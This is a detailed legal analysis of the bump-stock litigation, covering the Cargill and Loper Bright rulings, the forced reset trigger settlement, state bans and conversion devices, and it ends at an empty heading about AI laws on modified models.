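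The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, had split eight to eight in 2021, which left a lower court's ruling for ATF in place. A three-judge panel took up the question again in a suit by Scott Hardin, a Kentucky man who owned several bump stocks. Judge Gilman (2023), in *Hardin v. ATF*, counted 22 opinions in the earlier bump-stock cases, running to nearly 350 pages, and declined to add much to them. He thought the statute had to be ambiguous because so many reasonable judges had reached opposite conclusions about it, and he took ATF's own "flip-flop" as further evidence.

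Gilman refused to defer to ATF, but he left room for deference on some statutes with criminal penalties. Much of securities, tax and environmental law can be enforced both civilly and criminally, and the agencies that run those systems have technical knowledge that judges lack. The machine-gun ban is almost entirely criminal, and Gilman saw nothing technical in deciding which weapons it is a crime to possess. He therefore applied the rule of lenity instead and ruled for Hardin.

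He borrowed two analogies from Judge James Ho's concurrence in the Fifth Circuit, which argued that judges should not extend a criminal statute to something merely because it is as bad as what the statute covers. One was an 1820 case in which the Supreme Court held that a statute on manslaughter on the "high seas" did not cover a killing on a river, although Congress was very unlikely to have wanted the two treated differently. The other was designer drugs, which chemists made by altering the composition of banned drugs. These could be just as lethal, but all three branches of government agreed that the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 did not cover them, so Congress passed a new statute on drug analogues in 1986.

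Gilman and Wilkins agreed that ATF's reading was possible but not the only possible one. They differed over how much doubt lenity requires. Wilkins required a grievous ambiguity, while Gilman held that the government loses unless its reading is "unambiguously correct". A judge who thinks ATF has slightly the better of a close argument would therefore rule for ATF under Wilkins's test and for the owner under Gilman's. Both could cite Supreme Court precedents for their tests.

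| Decision | Was the definition ambiguous? | Deference to ATF | Role of lenity | Effect on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit, *Guedes*, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Last resort, after deference | Stayed in force |
| Briscoe for the Tenth Circuit, *Aposhian*, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Did not displace deference | Stayed in force |
| Wilkins for the D.C. Circuit, *Guedes*, 2022 | Not enough to matter | Not needed | None without grievous ambiguity | Upheld |
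| Full Fifth Circuit, *Cargill*, 2023 | At least ambiguous | None | Decided the case | Held unlawful |
| Gilman for the Sixth Circuit, *Hardin*, 2023 | Yes | None | Decided the case | Held unlawful |

The *Guedes Cert Petition* (2023) cited this confusion as one reason for Supreme Court review, noting that even the courts that found the definition ambiguous disagreed on whether Chevron or lenity came next.

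### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court took Cargill's case instead and ruled for him 6–3 on June 14, 2024. The decision did not settle the questions about Chevron and lenity. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) noted that the Court never addressed whether ATF was due any deference. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, thought the text was clear enough to decide the case without either rule.

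Thomas started with the word "function", which dictionaries defined as the way a thing acts to fulfil its purpose. A trigger's purpose is to set off the firing mechanism. He therefore concluded that, on a rifle with an ordinary curved trigger, a function of the trigger is the physical movement that fires a shot.

He then described how an AR-15-style rifle fires. Pulling the trigger releases a spring-loaded hammer, which swings forward and strikes the firing pin. As the rifle reloads, it swings the hammer back, and a part called the disconnector catches it. The disconnector holds the hammer as long as the shooter keeps the trigger back, so the rifle cannot fire again. When the trigger moves forward, the hammer returns to its starting position, ready for another pull. Machine-gun versions have an extra part, the auto sear, which releases the hammer again while the shooter is still holding the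 trigger back.

A bump stock adds nothing like an auto sear. The trigger still has to move forward and reset after every shot, so Thomas reasoned that each shot results from a separate function of the trigger. In his view, the stock only shortens the time between those functions and doesn't turn the rifle into a machine gun any more than "a lightning-fast trigger finger" would.

ATF argued that only the first shot involves a pull, because afterwards the finger stays still while the rifle moves. Thomas saw no difference between bending a finger to press a trigger and pushing a trigger against a finger. He also relied on ATF's own regulation, which defined a single function as a pull "and analogous motions". ATF conceded that a shooter could fire the first shot by sliding the rifle forward onto the finger, and that this was an analogous motion. Thomas replied that every later bump must then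 be an analogous motion too.

That argument is less damaging than it looks. ATF held that a bump counts as a function of the trigger when it starts a burst of fire but not when it continues one. This is consistent if "function of the trigger" means the act that starts the firing, but the two sides disagreed about whether it does.

Thomas's next and stronger objection was that ATF's theory would also cover an ordinary semi-automatic rifle, which everyone agreed was not a machine gun. A skilled shooter can bump fire an unmodified rifle with the same steady push. If one initial act followed by steady pressure is a single function of the trigger when the rifle has a bump stock, it should also be one when the rifle has none.

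Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that bump firing by hand demands far more of the shooter. That is a good reason to say that an unmodified rifle does not fire "automatically", and ATF had excluded belt loops from the ban on that ground. But it does not explain how the same act could be one function of the trigger with the stock and several without it, so any statutory difference between the two rifles had to come from the word "automatically".

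Thomas also rejected ATF's reading of "automatically". He wrote that even if a rifle with a bump stock fired several shots by a single function of the trigger, it would not do so automatically, because the shooter also has to push on the front grip with the other hand. The rifle stops firing if the shooter pushes too hard for the trigger to reset or too lightly to fire the next shot. Thomas adopted Judge Henderson's 2019 phrase that the rifle needs a single function of the trigger "and then some".

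ATF pointed out that a conventional machine gun also needs continuing effort, since it stops when the shooter lets go of the trigger. Thomas answered that holding a trigger down is part of making it function, while pushing on the front grip is something extra. He compared the bump stock with the Ithaca Model 37, a pump-action shotgun that fires each time the user works the pump while holding the trigger down. ATF accepted that this shotgun does not fire automatically, because the user works the pump by hand. Thomas called the two weapons indistinguishable on this point, but the comparison is strained, because the shotgun's user performs a separate action for every shot, while the bump-stock user keeps up one continuous push and the recoil supplies the rest of the motion.

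### The dissent

According to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers guns, the justices mainly disagreed about whether the statute concerned the shooter's pull or the firearm's mechanics. Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought it concerned the shooter's pull. She accepted Thomas's dictionary definitions but drew the opposite conclusion. In her view, a trigger's most important function is what it enables a person to do, so a single function of the trigger is a single act that starts the gun firing. She remarked that Thomas had needed six diagrams and an animation to explain the text's ordinary meaning.

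Some historical evidence supported Justice Sotomayor's dissent. Besides the NRA president's testimony, which ATF had also cited, the House and Senate reports on the 1934 bill described a machine gun as firing more than one shot "by a single pull of the trigger". At oral argument, Cargill's lawyer could not point to any evidence from the period that people understood "single function of the trigger" to mean the gun's internal mechanics. This is a weakness in the majority's case, although nobody in 1934 had much reason to distinguish those mechanics from the shooter's pull.

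Sotomayor also cited *Staples v. United States*, a 1994 case in which the Supreme Court described a machine gun as firing repeatedly "with a single pull of the trigger". This is weaker support for her view, because the phrase comes from a footnote explaining the Court's terms, and the case was about what a defendant has to know to be guilty. The D.C. Circuit had pointed out in 2019 that the same footnote mentions both the pull and the release of the trigger, so it does little to show which perspective counts.

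Sotomayor's account of "automatically" is stronger. She argued that a semi-automatic rifle already takes over the reloading, and a bump stock takes over pulling the trigger. Without the stock, a person who bump fires a rifle has to control the direction and distance of the recoil, keep the trigger finger in the right place and push the rifle forward again. The stock guides the recoil and gives the finger a place to rest, so the shooter only has to keep pushing forward. An M16 also needs constant pressure from the shooter, but backward on the trigger instead of forward on the grip. Requiring that pressure can be a safety feature, since a gun that keeps firing after an accidental pull is more dangerous than one that stops.

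Sotomayor accused the majority of changing perspective halfway through. Thomas interpreted "function of the trigger" by looking at the parts inside the rifle and treating the shooter's experience as irrelevant, but he interpreted "automatically" by looking at what the shooter's other hand was doing. Both choices weakened ATF's case. Thomas could reply that the statute's two requirements concern different things, but he had no independent reason for drawing the line between a backward pull and a forward push where he did. His conclusion that the rifle did not fire automatically depended on his earlier conclusion that only the trigger's own movement counts.

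### When a court will close a loophole

ATF relied on the law's purpose as well as on dictionary definitions. Courts presume that Congress does not pass useless laws, and they try to avoid readings that would make a statute trivial to evade. Justice Antonin Scalia called this the presumption against ineffectiveness. ATF argued that Congress restricted machine guns because they let people fire continuously without the hand movements otherwise needed. Because bump stocks do the same, ATF argued, a reading that made them legal would "exalt artifice above reality".

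Thomas's majority opinion and Sotomayor's dissent both took their test from *The Emily*, an 1824 decision in which the Supreme Court warned against readings that would make a law "in a great measure nugatory" and let offenders "elude its provisions in the most easy manner". Thomas concentrated on the first phrase and Sotomayor on the second.

Thomas argued that the presumption applies only when a reading would make a law useless or nearly so. His reading did not do that, because the machine-gun ban still covered every traditional machine gun. He reasoned that a law may be narrower than one of its possible purposes would suggest, and that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire if that was its concern. He added that ATF could hardly call his reading absurd when it had held the same view of bump stocks for almost a decade.

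Sotomayor was concerned that people could easily get around the law, because a ban on M16s does much less good if anyone can buy a legal accessory and fire an AR-15 at a similar rate. She quoted one bump stock's product page, which promised "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal". She thought the statute showed that Congress had anticipated evasion, because it covers guns that someone can readily restore to automatic fire, and conversion parts as well as complete weapons. She also relied on *Abramski v. United States*, a 2014 case about a man who bought a handgun for someone else. The Court had refused in that case to read a gun law in a way that would let buyers easily bypass it.

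Thomas answered the point about speed by arguing that legal bump stocks did not make anything newly possible, since Sotomayor had acknowledged that people can bump fire an unmodified rifle by hand. This is not very convincing, because a technique that takes strength and practice, and that spoils the shooter's aim, undermines a ban far less than a mass-market product that almost anyone can fit to a rifle.

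His more basic point, which is harder to answer, is that a judge must know what a law prohibits before saying that a product evades it. Bump stocks evade the law if Congress meant to ban rapid fire from a single human act, but they are simply a different product if it meant to ban guns that fire repeatedly from one movement of the trigger. A judge cannot use the presumption to choose between these readings, because it applies only after the judge has settled on one. Sotomayor found Congress's purpose in the history of gangsters and submachine guns, while Thomas found it in the statutory definition alone.

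*Cargill* therefore requires anyone who asks a court to close a loophole to show that the law would do almost nothing without the broader reading. Evidence that a product gives its users what the law was meant to deny them, or that its sellers advertise this, is not enough. Few laws meet this test, since most still cover the products legislators had in mind when they wrote them.

### Alito's concurrence

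Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority and wrote a three-paragraph concurrence. He conceded almost all of the dissent's point about purpose, writing that the Congress that enacted the definition would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, but this did not change his conclusion. He wrote that the Las Vegas shooting had strengthened the case for amending the statute, but that such an event "does not itself change the law's meaning".

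He then wrote that Congress could change the statute, and might already have done so if ATF had not reversed its position.

Alito's suggestion is plausible, though nobody can check what Congress would have done without the ATF rule. Members introduced bills within days of the shooting, when public pressure was highest. The NRA and many Republicans then asked ATF to act, and once it did, legislators had less reason to cast a difficult vote. The majority noted that similar bills also stalled in later years, but this is weak evidence against Alito because the rule was in force for most of that time and a statute would have banned something already illegal. However, the NRA opposed the broader bills from the start, and they might well have failed even if ATF had not acted. The record shows at most that the rule gave reluctant legislators an excuse not to act.

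### What applies beyond machine guns

Most of the majority's reasoning interprets one sentence in the tax code. The hammer and disconnector matter only because Congress wrote "function of the trigger", and the forward push matters only because it wrote "automatically" next to "by". If the definition had covered any device that lets a rifle fire more than 300 rounds a minute, it would have covered bump stocks, and most of Thomas's opinion would have been irrelevant. The argument about "analogous motions" is narrower still, since it depends on the wording of ATF's own regulation.

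Other parts of the opinion would apply to any agency. A regulator cannot extend a definition to a new product merely because the product does the same harm, and a disaster does not expand its powers. If its theory would also cover things it says are lawful, a court will ask why it treats them differently, and "the new product makes it easier" may not be a good enough answer. An agency may change its mind, but if it spent years telling people a product was legal, those statements will be quoted against it. Thomas used ATF's earlier decisions as evidence that the narrower reading was sensible.

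The majority did not rely on lenity. If the Court had followed the Sixth Circuit and done so, regulators outside criminal law could have read *Cargill* as limited to criminal statutes. Because Thomas found the text clear, his method applies equally to civil statutes. But the Court left the dispute between Gilman and Wilkins unresolved, so lower courts still have no settled answer on how much doubt triggers lenity.

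The ruling left Congress free to legislate on bump stocks, because the Court only interpreted an existing statute and did not find that the Constitution protects the devices.

### Loper Bright

*Cargill* left Chevron in place, so an agency that reclassified a product under an unclear definition could still ask a court for the deference that the D.C. Circuit gave ATF in 2019. Two weeks later, on June 28, 2024, the same six justices overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a challenge by herring-fishing companies to a regulation that made them pay for government-required observers on their boats. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs court review of agencies, requires judges to decide for themselves what a law means. They may not accept an agency's reading merely because the law is ambiguous.

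A judge may still learn from an agency's view, and Roberts thought that view especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. ATF's final reading of the 1934 definition would have been weak on both counts, because ATF announced it 84 years later, after reversing itself at least twice.

*Loper Bright* ended the deference to agencies on which *Aposhian* and the first *Guedes* decision relied. The approach Wilkins took in 2022 survives, although the Supreme Court disagreed with his conclusion. An agency can still reclassify a product and win, but only if a judge independently decides that its reading of the statute is the best one. Close calls no longer favour the agency, and in a criminal case the rule of lenity may favour the other side.

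Congress can still give an agency the power to fill in a definition. Roberts accepted that some statutes do this, and said that courts must then make sure the agency stays within the limits Congress set. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit thought ATF's general power to issue "needful" regulations was enough to justify deference. After *Loper Bright*, such a general power is unlikely to let an agency settle what a disputed term means. Drug law gives the Attorney General a more specific power to add substances to the controlled lists, and the Supreme Court upheld a delegation of that kind in 1991. Congress has never given ATF an equivalent power to add devices to the definition of a machine gun.

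## 2024 to 2026: rapid-fire devices after the ruling

Within six weeks of *Cargill*, a federal judge in Texas applied the decision to a different device, the forced reset trigger. It replaces a rifle's trigger assembly and uses the gun's own action to push the trigger back to its starting position after each shot, so the shooter can fire again very quickly. Rare Breed Triggers began selling one, the FRT-15, in December 2020. Gun Tests' *DOJ, ATF Give in on Forced Reset Triggers* reports, citing court documents, that the company sold about 100,000 of them before the 2025 settlement, mostly for just under $400 each.

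ATF moved much faster than it had with bump stocks. It classified the FRT-15 as a machine gun in July 2021 and the Wide Open Trigger, which works on the same principles, that October. It wrote no new regulation for either, because its examiners could apply the definitions in the bump-stock rule. According to Judge Reed O'Connor's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2024) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, ATF then sent owners warning notices and seized triggers, and the Justice Department sued Rare Breed and brought criminal charges against some owners. Armed agents came to the home of one plaintiff, Patrick Carey, who gave up two triggers.

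On an ordinary semi-automatic rifle, a spring returns the trigger once the shooter relaxes their finger. With the FRT-15, the bolt carrier slides back after each shot and pushes the hammer, which forces the trigger forward. The trigger then stays locked until the bolt has closed and the rifle is safe to fire. A shooter who keeps pressing will fire again as soon as the lock releases. ATF said in court filings that the rate of fire in its tests could match or exceed an M16's.

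*Cargill* supported arguments on both sides of the dispute over forced reset triggers. Such a trigger moves separately for every shot, and on Justice Thomas's reading each movement is a separate function. But he reasoned that a bump stock does not make a rifle fire "automatically" because the shooter must push with the other hand, and a forced reset trigger needs no such push. A rifle fitted with one would presumably count as a machine gun under the one-handed test that commenters proposed to ATF in 2018.

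A weapon must meet both requirements to be a machine gun, so the separate trigger movements were enough for the owners to win. On July 23, 2024, O'Connor ruled that ATF had exceeded its authority. He said the result followed from *Cargill*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rule Expanding ‘Machinegun’ Definition Struck by Texas Judge* (2024).

A federal judge in New York had reached the opposite conclusion in September 2023, before *Cargill*, and barred Rare Breed from selling the triggers. The same experts testified in both courts, and O'Connor found no dispute about how the device works. As with bump stocks, the judges disagreed only about what the statute means.

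### The settlement

The government appealed O'Connor's ruling, and ATF argued in its brief to the Fifth Circuit that *Cargill* confirmed the agency's longstanding view that devices of this type are machine guns. No appeals court decided whether that was right. After the change of administration in January 2025, the Justice Department settled with Rare Breed, the defendant in the New York case, and with the plaintiffs in the Texas case. The department's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), dated May 13, also resolved a forfeiture case in Utah.

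The government promised not to enforce the machine-gun ban against anyone for possessing or transferring a forced reset trigger, provided that the trigger works as O'Connor described and its maker did not design it for a handgun. NRA-ILA (2025), the NRA's lobbying arm, quoted these two conditions from the agreement, but AP's *Justice Department deal ends a ban on an aftermarket trigger* (2025) and other news coverage largely omitted them.

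Rare Breed in turn agreed not to design triggers for handguns or encourage anyone to install its triggers on handguns. It also agreed to promote safe use and to enforce its patents against infringement that could threaten public safety (Department of Justice, 2025).

The department told the public that Rare Breed would not develop triggers for "any pistol", but the agreement's handgun condition defines a handgun as a firearm whose magazine loads into the grip. That definition covers ordinary service pistols but excludes short pistols built like an AR-15 or an MP5, a German submachine gun, because their magazines load in front of the trigger. In an interview quoted in Smoking Gun's *Rare Breed AK-47 and MP5 Forced Reset Triggers in Production* (2025), a Rare Breed officer said the company already had models for the AK-47 and the MP5 in production.

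The patent condition is stranger because it gives Rare Breed, a private company, the job of keeping competitors out of a market that the government had spent four years trying to close. When Rare Breed sued a Wyoming firm over four patents in January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Trigger Device Maker Sues Rival Over Patents Following DOJ Deal* (2026) described a flurry of suits that had begun the previous May. These suits may reduce the number of sellers, but they give Rare Breed no reason to sell fewer triggers itself, and a patent holder can always license a rival instead of suing it.

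The government also agreed to return triggers it had seized or that owners had surrendered, unless they were evidence in a criminal case or subject to forfeiture. ATF's *Rare Breed Triggers’ FRT-15s and Wide-Open Triggers (WOTs) Return* (2026) set out the procedure. ATF accepted requests for months after the original deadline of September 30, 2025, and said it would dispose of whatever remained after June 1, 2026. It would not return triggers to people legally barred from having guns or send them to states that prohibit the devices.

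More than a dozen states and Washington, D.C., had sued over the settlement. They dropped the case on April 23, 2026, after ATF confirmed to the court that it would not return triggers to the plaintiff states. Owners there could have ATF transfer a trigger to a place where it was legal, or give it up, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Protections Against Forced Reset Trigger Returns in California* (2026). The states had also objected to the decision to stop enforcing the federal restrictions, as Bloomberg Law's *States Drop Suit Over DOJ Reversal on Forced Reset Gun Triggers* (2026) noted, but they won no comparable assurance on enforcement. ATF's assurance did not cover new sales, so a state that wants to keep new triggers out has to rely on its own statute and police.

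### ATF deletes the bump-stock text

ATF removed the two sentences about bump stocks from its regulations on May 6, 2026, almost two years after the Supreme Court struck them down. It did not invite public comment, reasoning that no comment could have changed its duty to follow the Court.

The deletion left part of the 2018 rule in place. Before 2018, ATF's separate definition for arms imports described a machine gun as one that could fire automatically "by a single pull of the trigger". The 2018 rule replaced that phrase with the statute's "single function of the trigger", and ATF kept the replacement. Before the ban, the import definition was the only place where ATF's regulations stated the "single pull" reading, which the agency later defended up to the Supreme Court. The regulations no longer state that reading anywhere.

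In the Federal Register notice, ATF estimated that a legal bump-stock market would be worth about $20.5 million a year. It assumed that manufacturers would make 62,084 bump stocks a year, a figure from its 2018 analysis, and sell them at an average of $330. ATF thought the production figure was probably too low, because buyers and manufacturers no longer had to worry that the devices might be classified as machine guns.

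The estimate is a weak measure of benefit. It counts all sales revenue without subtracting production costs, and its average price comes from retail prices that ATF collected for the 2018 rule, adjusted for inflation and weighted by a method ATF did not explain. ATF also put the costs of lifting the ban at zero. In 2018 it had expected the ban to reduce casualties in mass shootings, although it could not say by how much. If it was right, lifting the ban has a cost that ATF should at least have listed as unquantified.

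### Mechanical bump stocks

The deleted text had covered all bump stocks, but *Cargill* did not cover mechanical ones, in which a spring pushes the rifle forward. In May 2026, ATF did not say whether mechanical bump stocks are legal, but said it would rely on the statute and court decisions. In *Bump Stocks*, its page for owners, ATF specified that "non-mechanical" bump stocks are no longer prohibited as machine guns.

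The argument for legality is that a mechanical bump stock still makes the trigger move and reset for every shot, so even the Akins Accelerator was never a machine gun under Thomas's test.

The argument against the Accelerator is that a spring supplies the forward pressure that a shooter using an ordinary bump stock applies by hand. Thomas relied on that manual pressure to conclude that a rifle with a bump stock does not fire automatically, so his reasoning on that point would not cover the Accelerator. In 2009, the Eleventh Circuit also upheld ATF's decision that the Accelerator was a machine gun.

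The argument for legality looks better, because firing automatically is not enough by itself to make a weapon a machine gun. O'Connor's decision supports it too, since a forced reset trigger also uses the gun's mechanism to do repeated work that a shooter would otherwise do. But the government's promise not to prosecute covers only forced reset triggers. Someone who built a new Accelerator today would be relying on a prediction about what a court would hold, without the two letters Akins had, and would risk up to ten years in prison if the prediction was wrong.

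### Congress and the states

Justice Alito had written that Congress could settle the matter by amending the statute, and two bills were already pending. *The Supreme Court Struck Down the Federal Ban on Bump Stocks*, a summary by the gun-control group Everytown, listed the BUMP Act in the Senate, with three sponsors and 27 cosponsors, and a House bill with more than 150. Both had Republican sponsors. Four days after the ruling, Senate Democrats asked to pass the BUMP Act by unanimous consent, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, objected. Congress had not changed the statutory definition that ATF quoted when it deleted its rule in May 2026.

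After the Court struck down the rule in 2024, legislators could no longer say that ATF had dealt with the problem, but they still did not act. This counts somewhat against Alito's suggestion that Congress might have acted if ATF had stuck to its earlier view. It isn't a fair test, though, because nearly seven years had passed since the Las Vegas shooting.

States did more. Eleven had banned bump stocks by the time of ATF's 2018 rule, and Everytown counted sixteen when the Supreme Court ruled. Everytown's *Bump Stocks Prohibited* now lists eighteen, after Oregon and Colorado passed laws in 2025. *Bump Stocks*, from the gun-control group Giffords, lists the same eighteen state laws, although its introduction still gives the older count of sixteen states plus the District of Columbia.

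State legislators did not have to fit bump stocks into a definition from 1934. They could write a new one, and they went about it in quite different ways:

| What the definition depends on | Example | What the law covers |
|---|---|---|
| A named device | Massachusetts | Bump stocks and trigger cranks, added by name to the state's definition of a machine gun |
| A machine gun's rate of fire | Vermont | Replacement stocks that use recoil and are intended to raise the rate to that of a fully automatic firearm |
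| The same gun's normal rate of fire | Colorado | Any device or part that raises the rate above the standard rate of the gun without it |
| How the shooter operates the trigger | Nevada | Devices that remove the need for a separate movement for each function of the trigger, and that also materially raise the rate of fire or approximate a machine gun |

Massachusetts shows how easily a legislature can draft a bump-stock ban. It had already restricted weapons that fire repeatedly "by one continuous activation of the trigger", according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *A Multistate Review of Government Responses to Bump Stocks*. After Las Vegas it added bump stocks by name. From February 2018 nobody could keep one, even at home or if they had bought it legally. ATF tried to do the same ten months later and failed, because it had no power to add to the devices restricted by law.

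A law that names a device gives owners clear notice, but it may not cover later devices with different names. Some legislatures therefore describe the mechanism as well. New Jersey's bump-stock definition covers devices that use recoil to work the trigger repeatedly, and the state separately bans trigger cranks, which fire repeatedly as the shooter turns a handle. Giffords considers these definitions too narrow to cover every device that increases a rifle's rate of fire.

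A test based on rate of fire avoids that problem but needs a baseline. Vermont and Washington use the rate of a fully automatic firearm, which varies from gun to gun. Giffords says the Las Vegas gunman's rifles fired nine shots per second, or 540 a minute. That is well below the 700 to 950 of a military M16 but above the roughly 450 of the American M3 submachine gun from the Second World War. The prosecution and defense could therefore plausibly disagree about whether a bump stock firing 540 rounds a minute reaches the rate of a fully automatic firearm.

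Colorado avoids choosing a machine gun for comparison, but a semi-automatic rifle has no single standard rate of fire either. It fires as fast as someone pulls the trigger, and a professional can pull it up to three times as fast as an ordinary shooter. Read literally, Colorado's definition might cover the lighter triggers that many competition shooters fit to shoot a little faster. A similar Illinois law covers only parts that their makers designed to increase the rate of fire, which should protect at least some accessories with another purpose.

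Nevada's wording is the most interesting because it works even under Thomas's reading of the federal statute. It covers a device even if the trigger functions once per shot, provided the shooter does not have to make a separate movement for each function. This is in effect the rule that ATF said Congress had enacted in 1934. A bump stock is covered because the finger stays still. A binary trigger, which fires once on the pull and once on the release, probably is not, because the shooter moves each time. A competition trigger would not be covered either.

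Virginia took a greater risk by using almost the same words as ATF's failed regulation. Its law covers devices that harness recoil to let a rifle fire more than one shot "by a single pull of the trigger." A Virginia defendant could cite *Cargill* to argue that every bump is a new pull. That argument should fail because a law written to ban devices that harness recoil would cover almost nothing if bump-stock rifles did not count. Even Thomas would let a court prefer the broader reading in that situation.

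Penalties vary between states as much as definitions do. Possession is a misdemeanour in New York and carries up to life in prison in Massachusetts. Texas again treats a non-mechanical bump stock like any other accessory.

### Florida stops defending its ban

Florida banned bump-fire stocks in 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland. The Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) defines them by rate of fire, as any tool or accessory used to "mimic automatic weapon fire" or to fire faster than a person could unaided. In *Roberts v. Swearingen* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2019), a challenger argued that a screwdriver could count as a bump-fire stock because the definition includes any "tool".

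Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced on November 13, 2026, that his office would no longer defend convictions under the state's bump-stock ban on appeal, according to CBS News' *Florida AG calls state's bump stock ban unconstitutional* (2026). He made the familiar complaint that the law's wording was too broad and seemed to cover trigger improvements with lawful uses, but he mainly argued that the Second Amendment protects semi-automatic guns fitted with these accessories, so a state may not ban the whole class. Focal News' *Florida Attorney General Declares Bump Stock Ban Unconstitutional, Halts Defense of Convictions* (2026) noted that no court had struck down the law and the legislature had not repealed it.

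The practical status of Florida's bump-stock ban is unclear. *James Uthmeier AG Opinion regarding section 790.222, Bump-fire stocks* (backpacker_c, 2026), a post on the Free Republic forum, reproduces a passage in which Uthmeier wrote that executive officials in Florida cannot lawfully enforce the ban. But an attorney general's opinion does not bind the courts, and Florida's local prosecutors are elected separately. A prosecutor could still charge someone with a felony that carries up to five years in prison, obtain a conviction and then find that nobody in the attorney general's office is willing to defend it.

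Both sides of the constitutional question can use *Cargill*. Owners can cite the holding that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun, which helps them present the rifle as one of the ordinary semi-automatic guns that millions of people own. A state can cite Alito's concession that the combination can be as lethal as a machine gun, since courts have generally allowed governments to ban machine guns. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, so a legislature that avoids ATF's mistake by drafting its ban perfectly may still lose on constitutional grounds.

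### Why the gun-kit rule survived

Nine months after *Cargill*, ATF won a case that looked rather similar. It concerned a 2022 ATF rule on kits for assembling untraceable guns at home, often called ghost guns. The rule treated many of these kits as firearms, so sellers had to get a licence, mark the kits with serial numbers and run background checks. Manufacturers and gun owners argued that a box of parts was not a firearm and that ATF had again rewritten a statute. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7 to 2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, with Thomas and Alito dissenting.

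The case concerned a different statute, the Gun Control Act of 1968, which defines a firearm to include any weapon that "may readily be converted to expel a projectile by the action of an explosive". Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the majority opinion, considered a kit called Buy Build Shoot, which contained everything needed to build a pistol. Someone who had never seen the kit before had used common tools to assemble a working gun from it in 21 minutes. Gorsuch thought the kit was readily convertible by any standard.

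The challengers replied, reasonably, that the statute requires a "weapon" and unassembled parts are not yet one. Gorsuch answered that people often use the name of a finished thing for an unfinished one, as when a novelist calls an incomplete manuscript a novel. He also noted that the statute lists starter guns as weapons, even though someone has to modify a starter gun before it can fire a bullet.

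The Court upheld the rule only "on its face", because the challengers had attacked the whole rule before ATF applied it to anyone. ATF therefore needed to show only that some kits met the definition. A kit that takes days of skilled machining might not meet it. The majority took the same approach to unfinished frames and receivers, which the Act covers in a separate clause that does not mention conversion. It noted that ATF had for decades treated some unfinished frames as covered. ATF could not claim the same consistency on bump stocks.

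ATF would still have lost *Cargill* if Congress had put "may readily be converted" into the machine-gun definition. That wording extends a law to things that can readily be made into what the law restricts. A Buy Build Shoot kit, for example, can be made into a pistol, and nobody disputes that a pistol is a firearm. But the Court held that even a rifle already fitted with a bump stock is not a machine gun, so it does not matter how readily an owner can fit the stock. The definition already has wording on restoration and conversion parts, which did not help ATF.

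Adding "may readily be converted" to the machine-gun definition might also have covered millions of ordinary rifles, because a small illegal part can turn an AR-15 into a true machine gun. The challengers in *VanDerStok* raised a similar worry, and Gorsuch noted the government's assurance that AR-15 receivers do not count as machine-gun receivers.

The gun-kit rule then faced the same constitutional objection as Florida's ban. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that the rule violates the Second Amendment because it conflicts with a colonial tradition of making guns at home, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. The Supreme Court's decision did not prevent this ruling because the justices had decided only whether the rule fit the statute.

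### Devices the statute plainly bans

Even if ATF had won every one of these cases, a ban might not have worked in practice. Machine-gun conversion devices, which are illegal on anyone's reading of the statute, provide some evidence on this. The best known are auto sears, including the small "switches" that people fit to pistols. Lickenbrock (2026), a firearms analyst at Everytown, told Vermont legislators that these devices convert semi-automatic firearms into fully automatic machine guns. They don't rely on bumping or resetting. ATF excluded them from the forced reset trigger settlement, and the owner of an unregistered one can face the same ten-year sentence as for a complete machine gun.

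Conversion devices have spread anyway. In a national assessment of gun trafficking, ATF reported that it took 814 of them into custody from 2012 to 2016 and 5,454 from 2017 to 2021. In a later volume, it reported that the number of devices police recovered and submitted for tracing rose almost ninefold, from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023.

These figures somewhat overstate the growth, because part of the increase must come from police learning to recognise switches. A switch is about the size of a coin, and many officers would not have recognised one in 2019. Recoveries also depend on how many guns police seize and how often they ask ATF to trace them. But it is hard to believe that better recognition explains a ninefold rise. The devices are cheap, sellers abroad ship them by post, and anyone with a 3D printer and the right file can make one.

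The ban on switches has probably still had some effect. Slide Fire and Rare Breed could advertise, take credit cards and sell through ordinary retailers. Between them they sold several hundred thousand bump stocks and forced reset triggers, probably to a somewhat smaller number of buyers, since some bought several. Nobody sells switches that way. Police have recovered far fewer switches than that, but they find only a fraction of those that exist, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. A reasonable guess is that an enforceable ban keeps an add-on away from casual customers, who would buy it in a shop but won't risk prison for it, and does much less to stop people who already intend to commit crimes.

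States have responded by adding their own penalties. A news report in the Alaska Legislature's files described new felony laws in 2025 in Alabama, under a Republican governor, and New Mexico, under a Democratic one. Alabama's law followed a shooting that killed four people outside a Birmingham lounge. Police believed the gunmen had used conversion devices. Such laws let local prosecutors bring cases without waiting for federal ones. Virginia's governor at the time, Glenn Youngkin, signed a ban on auto sears but vetoed a bill to extend the state's trigger-activator law to more devices that increase a gun's rate of fire. Politicians are evidently less willing to ban devices that imitate a machine gun than parts that turn a gun into one.

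In 2025 California went further and regulated the gun itself, banning the sale of certain pistols, chiefly Glocks and copies of them, whose design makes a switch easy to fit. The switches were already illegal, and Everytown (2026) praised legislators for addressing the pistols' design. The law puts the burden on a manufacturer that can change its product, instead of on thousands of anonymous sellers who can't all be found. It also takes a popular pistol off the market for buyers who would never have fitted a switch to it.

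## 2023 to 2026: AI laws that try to cover modified models

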